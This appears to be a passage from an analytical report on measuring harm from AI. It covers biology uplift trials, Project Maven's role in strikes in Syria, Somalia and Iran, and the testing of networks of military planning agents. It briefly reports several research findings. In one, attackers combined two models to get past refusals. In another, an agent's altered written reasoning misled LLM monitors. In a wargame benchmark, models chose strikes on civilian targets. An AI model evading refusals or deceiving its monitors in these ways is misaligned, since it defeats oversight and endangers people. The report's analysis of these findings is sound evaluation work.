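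A trial would almost certainly miss each small increase. The sample-size formula in the section on NIST's pilot gives about 110 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 17%, and about 32,000 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%. A company that treats the lack of a significant difference from the previous model as evidence of safety could approve all thirteen models.

Developers who compare their models with rivals' can reasonably argue that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available to download. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

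Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up, and they recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend. These reviews need a fixed baseline, such as what people can do without AI. A developer could compare a new model with its closest alternative to estimate the effect of releasing it, and with the no-AI baseline to estimate how much risk has built up since before AI.

Comparison groups without AI are getting harder to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block AI websites and the AI summaries in search results, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Researchers could instead reuse the results of an earlier group that had no AI, but without random assignment, a difference between the groups might be due to better instructional videos or more experienced participants.

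### Keeping up with new models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Two of the AI companies had released new models before the trial ended, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting on Mythos 5.1. The trial's modest estimate is therefore evidence about mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI.

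They recommend repeating such studies as models and users' skills change. Their measure of progress through intermediate steps could make repeat trials more informative, because it captures differences between people who all fail in the end. Using the same tasks each time would help researchers learn whether higher benchmark scores go with better laboratory results. Without evidence of that link, a benchmark is a poor substitute for a new trial. Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between models. On a virology test where experts average 22%, Anthropic reports 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1.

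Quicker tests also need updating. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for its higher biological and chemical threshold since at least May 2026. That threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapons.

A company can also apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic does this with its lower threshold, and says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Acting early avoids relying on an outdated trial, though it can inconvenience legitimate researchers and leaves the size of the uplift unknown. It works only while the company controls access to the model. Developers of open models have to decide before they publish the weights, when the only available trials may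 have tested much older models.

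## Project Maven: tracing one component's part in civilian deaths

The biology trials had a comparison group because researchers decided who could use a model. Only the armed forces could set up such a comparison for air strikes, and the US military keeps secret which of its strikes used AI. Outsiders studying how Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, has affected civilians have to rely on leaks, interviews and death counts. They have examined an attack on a vehicle in Syria in 2019, a rise in strikes in Somalia after 2017, and the bombing of a school in Iran in 2026.

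### What Maven does

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of Project Maven. Computer vision models, trained on large amounts of drone video and other images, detect objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text in one display, which staff use to find and track targets. Google was the military's first technology partner on the project but pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir replaced it.

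The Maven Smart System draws on more than 150 data sources, according to an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus (Kalinin, 2026, *Провал разведки и технологий*). It can produce a list of recommended targets, and people decide which ones to attack. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

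Maven is therefore a pipeline that contains several models, and its name can refer to different components. In the Syrian case, it means an image model that spotted a vehicle. In the Iranian case, it means software that recommended targets using intelligence records, and the image models' accuracy may have had nothing to do with what went wrong.

### Barisha: a correct detection that led to deaths

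In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the same article, that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The three men in the vehicle had just finished work at an olive press. The attack killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat.

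The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

On this account, the image model correctly detected a vehicle, which a standalone capability test would count as a success. Somebody then made the fatal mistake of taking the men for a threat. But without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so the model's correct output was probably a necessary cause of the deaths.

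Some invented figures show how better detection can add harm. Suppose 100 vehicles pass near raids like this one, and 80 of them carry only civilians. Observers notice 60% of the vehicles, and commanders mistakenly attack 5% of the civilian vehicles they know about. A model raises the share observers notice to 90%.

| | Civilian vehicles noticed | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Observers alone | 48 | 2.4 |
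| Observers with the model | 72 | 3.6 |
| Observers with the model, and mistaken attacks cut to 3% | 72 | 2.2 |

The model makes civilians safer only if the rate of mistaken attacks falls below about 3.3%, which depends on how well people identify what the model has found. The table leaves out the benefits of better detection. With the model, the troops would notice 18 of the 20 hostile vehicles instead of 12. Better detection can also save lives because an observer who sees a family enter a building can call off a strike.

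The early models were often poor detectors. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, repeats Manson's finding that their accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures don't measure how much harm the models did, because a false detection could lead troops to fire at something harmless, while failing to detect the men in Barisha might have spared them.

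### Somalia: more strikes and more deaths per strike

Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, had been tracking alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts from the article. The death counts are minimums, and the last column and the deaths per strike are calculated from these counts.

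| | Two years before | Two years after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

The rise in deaths is the product of the rise in strikes and the rise in deaths per strike:

79 / 25 = (153 / 64) × (0.516 / 0.391)

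3.16 = 2.39 × 1.32

At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 from the higher death rate. If the increase in deaths is instead divided using logarithms, as SaferAI did in its cybercrime models, the number of strikes accounts for 76% of it.

Most of the increase in deaths therefore came from the greater number of strikes, whatever caused that number to rise. An evaluator who looked only at deaths per strike would have reported a rise of about a third, even though total deaths had tripled. To carry out 153 strikes without killing more than 25 civilians, US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58%.

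The increase in strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that each strike became more likely to harm civilians is weaker. The fractions in the table imply that about 9 strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and at least 31 in the later one. If the strikes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

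The counts also vary by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The low end is less than the 104 deaths Shabibi counted over just four years, so the two counts must use different data or different rules for what to include. One possible reason is that the 91 covers only incidents for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair or US forces confirmed the harm. When weaker reports are included, the alleged total is 244 to 407.

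US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths. In early 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. It had internally tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The official figures are too small to show any trend, so researchers have to use Airwars' estimates despite their uncertainty.

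### Why the comparison doesn't isolate Maven

Maven was one of several changes. In March 2017, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Bot Mutiny explains that before then, US forces had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that they wouldn't harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors.

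These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without AI. A drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia after Maven arrived told The Intercept that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". The analyst was describing a failure of the deployed system that a better image model might not have fixed.

Maven would also have led to more strikes if it worked as intended, since its goals included finding more targets and acting on them faster. The data are therefore consistent with Maven having a large harmful effect, no effect, or even a beneficial one. If looser rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike, an increase of only 32% could mean that Maven prevented some deaths. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise, and that nobody can establish AI's role from so few cases while the Pentagon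 hides which strikes used it. He also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so a monthly count of strikes could show how much the number had already risen by December. This would be only a small clue, because commanders may have needed more than nine months to use their new freedom. The gap also means that the "before" figures include some strikes under the looser rules.

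### The data that could isolate Maven's effect

Researchers could learn more by comparing two regions where the military loosened its rules at the same time but introduced Maven in only one. Suppose strikes rose from 30 to 75 a year in the region with Maven and from 30 to 60 in the other. If the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the changes they shared would explain 30 of the 45 additional strikes in the first region, and Maven would explain the other 15. Iraq and Syria can't serve as the comparison for Somalia, because Maven reached all three in the same month, according to Shabibi.

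The Pentagon's own records would be more useful. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether staff used Maven, what it showed them, what they already knew, which rules applied and who approved it. They would also need an independent count of civilian deaths.

They would need the same records for targets that staff considered and rejected. If Maven shows an analyst that a supposed weapons store is a clinic, and the military doesn't strike it, the benefit doesn't appear in any list of strikes. This resembles the selective labels problem in the bail study.

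Even complete records could mislead if staff turned to Maven mostly in difficult cases. The military could avoid this problem, without endangering anyone, by running an experiment on old drone footage. It could choose at random which analysts work with Maven, ask all of them to identify threats, and count how often each group mistakes civilians for fighters. The result would show whether Maven improves the analysts' judgement. The experiment wouldn't show whether commanders order more strikes when they have Maven, which seems to have mattered more in Somalia.

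### Minab: a school on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

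Reports differ on how many people the strike killed. In March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that at least 175 had died, while Livingstone reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

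The Pentagon began an investigation in March but hasn't published the results. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Kalinin retells it, and so does Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Erfan's headline overstates the case against AI, since the article describes three failures that reinforced each other.

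The intelligence was out of date. The main military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, the team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school before the strike. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, had reported the same cut in July. The team belonged to a wider programme that called for detailed mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that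 the administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force.

The third failure was overreliance on Maven. EconoTimes, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Staff had spent hours building target lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven it took minutes. Some staff at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much, and some expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself. This looks like automation bias, though the evidence comes from officials' recollections rather than a measurement of how carefully staff checked the list.

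Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Former officials, speaking about such systems in general, similarly told Newsweek that the systems largely performed their tasks as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Software can work as intended and still recommend a school as a target if its records describe the school as a military base.

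US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over four times the number of strikes Airwars counted in Somalia in four years. After a month the total was 13,000. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in one count, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters. If so, there are hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with, and even the Pentagon's complete records couldn't show what difference Maven made in this war.

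### Removing one cause at a time

We can look for the causes of the Minab strike by changing one part of the reported chain at a time, while keeping the rest the same, and asking whether the missiles would still have hit the school. We can't test the answers, so they are judgements based on press accounts.

| Single change | Would the missiles still have hit the school? | What the answer depends on |
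|---|---|---|
| The main database identifies the building as a school | Probably not | Whether staff would have acted on the correct record |
| Staff build the target list without Maven | Uncertain | Whether they would have had time to check the site |
| Central Command still has ten civilian-harm specialists | Uncertain | Whether one of them would have reviewed this site |
| Maven flags the old intelligence | Perhaps not | Whether it had access to the newer evidence and staff heeded the warning |
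| The person who approves targets rejects this one | No | Whether that person had any reason to doubt the record |

More than one of these changes could have prevented the strike by itself, so the strike can have more than one necessary cause. In the nuclear section's terms, the old record and the failure of every later check form a minimal cut set, because the children would have lived if any one of the checks had worked. The database error therefore doesn't rule out that Maven played a part, and the error still mattered even though Maven could have caught it.

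The question about Maven is the hardest to answer because it depends on the baseline. Without Maven, staff with the same orders might have copied targets from the same database by hand, and the school could have been among them. Or they might have managed only 100 targets on the first day and checked each one properly. They might also have postponed the Minab strike until the following week, which would have saved the children only if somebody had corrected the database record by then.

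Changing one thing at a time can also hide causes that work together. Suppose that a specialist needs an hour to check a target against recent images and works for 12 hours before the strikes begin. The specialists choose targets at random and always recognise a school. The chance that they find it is then:

| Specialists | Targets | Targets they can check | Chance of finding the school |
|---|---|---|---|
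| 1 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

With these invented figures, restoring the team or slowing the pace would probably not have saved the school by itself, but doing both would have. An investigator who tested each change separately might conclude that neither the staff cuts nor the pace mattered, although together they decided the outcome. Shapley values could turn the table into shares of the risk, but the shares would be only as accurate as the guesses behind them.

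None of this establishes who was at fault, because it isn't clear whose job it was to check the intelligence. Some staff apparently thought the software would do it, while its supplier says this wasn't its responsibility. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg didn't report that the software had ordered the attack. But a person's approval is a weak safeguard if they have only minutes to decide and see nothing that contradicts the record. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

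### What the model's developer could see

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

Claude may have had nothing to do with the school. It may also have summarised the outdated record for an officer, and a test of Claude's summaries would have rated that summary as good if it matched the record. Anthropic can test Claude thoroughly before delivery, but it can't compare the results with the harm that follows unless it knows how the military uses Claude. Xia and Zhu point out that a developer's tests leave out everyone further down the chain. This applies especially strongly here because secrecy prevents the developer from finding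 out what part its model played, even after a disaster.

The components also change. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. If Sankar is right, Claude's marginal uplift over the model that replaced it was small. His claim doesn't show how the system would perform without any language model. Because models can be replaced, investigators reconstructing the events of February need a record of which models were running at the time, and access to those versions.

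### Changes since Minab, and the case for AI in targeting

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that people missed. Erfan treats these changes as a fix for the gap that led to the strike. They suggest that software could have attempted the check earlier, but they don't prove that Maven malfunctioned or that the new features would have recognised the school.

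Because the findings remain secret, outsiders can't tell whether the changes address the right failure. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the main report until after the November midterm elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review connected with Minab.

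Such systems could plausibly protect civilians. The false record at Minab stayed for years in a database that people maintained. One analyst noticed the school, but the record was not corrected. If somebody had connected the two systems, software that searches 150 sources could, in principle, have found the 2019 note and compared it with the target list in seconds. It could also repeat the check for every target, which a team of ten could not do at the pace of the Iran war.

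A Palantir spokesperson made this argument to Airwars and The Intercept, saying that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but Palantir's assurance can't replace a comparison of outcomes.

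The Pentagon could test the new features without risk to anyone by running them on target lists from before the war, including sites that later proved to be civilian, and counting how many of those sites they flag. It would also have to count false alarms. Suppose 5 targets in 1,000 are mistakes, and the software flags 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the other targets. Staff would get about 104 warnings, of which 4 would be correct, or one in 26. A team under pressure might start to dismiss the warnings, as hospital staff do with sepsis alerts.

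Even a successful test would not measure how commanders use the time the software saves. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If Maven halves the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake, but commanders respond by striking three times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes on civilians rises by half.

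## AI agents in military planning: when tests of the parts do not predict the whole

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for planning and targeting. An agent is a model, usually a language model, connected to software that lets it choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project builds on work by Palantir, the company behind Maven, and by Lumbra, a newer firm. The department said the agents don't select or strike targets on their own, and it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

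That promise may be hard to keep. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official outside the programme, speaking about the Pentagon's growing use of agents, called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible.

A system is composable if testers can predict its behaviour from the tested behaviour of its parts. Networks of agents often lack this property, so testers who examine each agent separately may still be unable to predict what the network will do.

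### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified what each method assumes about the system being tested, and found eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

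| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents invent new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | New tools and agents can join after certification |
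| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | A small early difference affects every later step |
| Stability | Test results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Agents build up memories that change their behaviour |
| Stability | The system's objective is fixed | Agents change their priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents act on each other's outputs |
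| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Agents work quickly, delegate tasks and are hard to follow |

One example shows why choosing test cases is hard. A system proposes moving two units. The first is a maintenance unit, which can move safely. The second protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. Testers who treat both moves as "unit reassignments" and test only the first would miss the danger.

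Richard and colleagues locate the problem in the reasoning that connects test results to a decision. To justify using a system, its operator needs a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. That argument fails if the system in use differs from the one tested, even if the tests were well run and the results accurate.

### What composability requires

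A component's test result carries over to a system only if the component behaves there much as it did in the test. Small differences are tolerable if engineers can trace them to how they connected the parts. But an agent in a network receives inputs that another agent has just written. Suppose a supply-planning agent passes every test using briefs that the testers prepared. In the network, a coordinating agent writes the brief and doesn't mention that a bridge is closed. The supply agent then plans a route over that bridge, although it is working exactly as well as it did in the test.

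Memory makes this worse. After a month of operations, the supply agent has notes that it didn't have when the testers examined it. If several agents share a memory, one mistaken note can change the behaviour of all of them at once.

Testers also need to know how the components affect each other. In ordinary software, an interface has a fixed specification, such as "fuel in litres, as a whole number", and testers can check that both sides follow it. Agents often exchange ordinary sentences instead. If one agent writes that "the northern road should be usable by morning", the next may treat the road as open or as doubtful. The coordinating agent may decide during the operation which other agents to use. An engineer can't draw a fault tree like those used for nuclear plants without knowing which parts depend on which.

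### Four ways the whole can fail

Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which a network can behave differently from what tests of its parts would suggest. The easiest to picture is joint inconsistency, in which each output is valid but the outputs contradict each other. In their example, separate agents plan a strike, the supplies for it and the collection of intelligence. Each plan is sound, but they assume different positions and times for the same forces. With some invented details, the plans might look like this:

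| Agent | Its plan | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Aircraft attack at 06:00 | The forward base has fuel by 05:00 |
| Supply | Trucks deliver fuel to the forward base at 09:00 | The aircraft leave after midday |
| Intelligence | A drone watches the target from 10:00 to 12:00 | The attack comes after the drone's report |

Each agent would pass a test of its own task, but the plans conflict. Aircraft that follow the strike plan will have no fuel, and even if they get fuel, they will attack before anyone has looked at the target. Human staff used to notice such conflicts when they discussed their plans. In the example, the coordinating agent takes over those discussions, which removes this informal check. A program could compare the times and places in all three plans, but only if each agent states its assumptions.

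Propagation occurs when an error passes from one agent to the next and comes to seem more credible. One agent might write that a building "may be" a command post. A second agent's summary leaves out "may be", and a third counts the original report and the summary as two sources. Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

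Suppose five agents work in sequence, each makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, and no agent corrects another. If the mistakes are independent, the share of final plans with at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If all five agents use the same model and tend to fail on the same cases, the share is lower, possibly as low as 2%. But the agents would then be bad at catching each other's mistakes, because the reviewing agent would probably have made the same ones.

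Emergence means that the network does something that nobody can trace to a particular component. This can be useful, since people build such networks partly so that agents can solve problems together, but it can also be dangerous. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker got harmful results 43% of the time by combining two models that each went along with fewer than 3% of harmful requests. The experiment shows that two models that are safe separately may not be safe together. Because the attacker was trying to cause harm, it doesn't show how often a planning network would fail in normal use.

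The last pathway is configuration, or how engineers connect the agents. Richard and colleagues cite recent work that found the choice of framework, the software that coordinates the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of network. In one, the agents don't communicate. In the others, they report to a coordinator, talk directly to each other, or do both. Like the ablations discussed earlier, varying the arrangement can show how much of a result comes from the connections.

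A network of agents can be arranged in too many ways to test them all. Ten agents with three possible settings each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Testers can cover every combination of settings for any two agents in fewer than 20 tests. This works well if failures involve only one or two agents at a time, but Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has established that failures in networks of agents are limited in this way.

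### Why testing the whole network may not be enough

Tests of the complete network can also mislead, because the same network can give different results each time it runs. This variation can hide a real improvement or produce a false one.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they can learn from each other's failures. Three versions of a system using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each attempted 100 simulated customer-service tasks twice. In one version, the agent saw a summary of earlier failures before it began. In another, it got a warning when it repeated an action from a failed attempt. In the third, the agents shared nothing. Each version succeeded on 54% of tasks on the second attempt, so sharing information made no detectable difference.

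On the first attempts, there were no earlier failures to share, so the three versions should have performed alike. Instead, the version with summaries beat the version with warnings by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the experiment, the version with summaries was 3 points behind. A team that had run the experiment only once might have published the 18-point gain as a real effect.

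The cleanest comparison was between the version with warnings and the one with no sharing. The difference was 10 points the first time and zero the second, for an average of 5 points (95% confidence interval −2 to +12). Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten improvements that other researchers had reported for networks of agents, and seven were smaller than 12 points.

Richard and colleagues cite this as evidence that the effects testers need to detect are smaller than the noise, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The ten results come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and scoring rules. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe their list as motivation for better testing, "not a verdict on the underlying systems". The noise also varies. When they tried the same model on 30 airline tasks, the differences between versions on the first attempt were close to zero. The 12-point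 limit depends on the number of tasks, and quadrupling them would roughly halve the width of the confidence interval. Some of the seven improvements may well be real. To find out, researchers would have to run the same network repeatedly and measure how much its results vary.

The sample-size formula from the section on NIST's pilot shows how many runs this takes. Suppose a network produces an acceptable plan in 50% of scenarios, and a new version is supposed to raise this to 55%. The average rate p is 0.525 and the difference d is 0.05, so each version needs about

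n = 16 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 0.05² ≈ 1,600

runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy give slightly more exact figures, and also calculate how many tasks testers need if they give both versions the same ones.

| Success rates to tell apart | Different tasks for each version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 per version | 1,003 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 per version | 249 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 per version | 110 |
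| 50% and 70% | 93 per version | 61 |

The customer-service benchmark has 114 public tasks. Even if both versions attempt all of them, one round can reliably detect only improvements of about 15 points or more. Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a precise result for those tasks but little information about the others.

Software can run thousands of simulated tasks in parallel, but exercises with real staff are much slower. If each took two hours, running 1,565 exercises for each of two versions would take 6,260 hours, or about 260 days without a break. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. By the rule of three, testers would need 3,000 runs without a dangerous contradiction to be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 contains one.

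### A test of language models in simulated wars

Most public evidence about language models in military decisions comes from standalone tests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. The crisis differed only in its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

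On each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian targets, which appear to break the laws-of-war rule that armies must distinguish civilians from fighters. Strikes on dual-use targets may be legal, depending on the circumstances.

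| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

LLaMA-3.1 chose significantly more civilian targets than Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o's average was between theirs, but the test was too small to distinguish it from either. The location made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

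These counts cover all six countries over a whole simulated war, which could include 252 choices over 14 turns, with three actions per country each turn. A player choosing at random would pick about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so all three models mostly avoided them, but not reliably, and even one strike on a hospital is a serious failure.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of a single decision would have missed this rise. The casualty figures are rough, and Drinkall recommends using them only to compare models. He also points out that offering so many kinds of strike may have made the models more aggressive.

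The benchmark can't show how many civilians would die if a military staff used one of these models. No people took part, so nobody could reject an illegal target, and there was no human result for comparison. The models played whole countries, which is a different job from drafting options for an officer, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. All three models are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

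The risk of an illegal strike depends on the staff who check a model's plans as well as on the model. In an invented example, model A proposes an illegal target in 2% of its plans, and the staff miss 5% of these. Model B does so in only 1% of its plans, but the staff trust it more and miss 20%. An illegal target then gets through in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of A's plans and 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% of B's, so B would cause twice as many illegal strikes despite its better benchmark score.

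The US Air Force has run experiments that do include people. In DASH-2, a 2025 experiment, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three (Breaking Defense, 2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that some proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. In a later experiment, DASH-3, 97% of the plans from the best AI tools were viable, compared with 48% of those from human planners (Breaking Defense, 2026).

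These experiments include a human baseline, which Drinkall's lacks, and the DASH-3 result is a strong sign that AI can help with this kind of planning. But comparing the best tools with ordinary human performance probably makes the AI look better than it is. Viability also doesn't measure civilian harm, since a tactically sound plan can still lead to a strike on the wrong building.

### Narrower claims and evidence that expires

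Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about a network of agents, even if they can't show that it is safe in general. They recommend starting with a bounded mission. The claim that agents can "support planning" is too vague to test. It would be much easier to test the claim that agents can draft supply plans for one brigade, in one region, using a fixed list of databases. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) also call for precision, because criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. Developers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate. Setting such limits is harder in war, where an enemy will try to create conditions the testers didn't consider.

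Testers should also judge the whole sequence of actions that leads to a plan. A plan may look good even though an agent took a unit's position from an old report or sent a message that nobody can take back. Testers can write rules for the sequence, such as "confirm a unit's position before assigning it a task", and apply them to every run, even when the plans are worded differently.

Thousands of records of agents' actions are too many for people to read, so testers may use another language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues consider such judges useful for finding cases that people should examine, but not reliable enough for certification. In one study they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%.

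Separate software can enforce some limits without relying on a judge's opinion. It can check an agent's actions before they take effect and block, for example, any order that a named officer hasn't authorised. Like the independent safety check that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for cars, this works even if the agent makes a mistake. But the software can enforce only precisely written rules, and it can apply them only to the information it has. A ban on striking schools would not have protected the school at Minab, because the database listed it as a military site.

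Test results also need to expire. An agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows, even though its software version stays the same and nothing prompts a new test. In one of Richard and colleagues' examples, a system tracks ships and passes its picture of the situation, including its own guesses, from one shift to the next. The incoming officer can't tell the guesses from observations. Richard and colleagues propose stating in advance which events would make the results expire, such as a new agent joining the network or a measured change in behaviour, and making somebody responsible for acting when one occurs.

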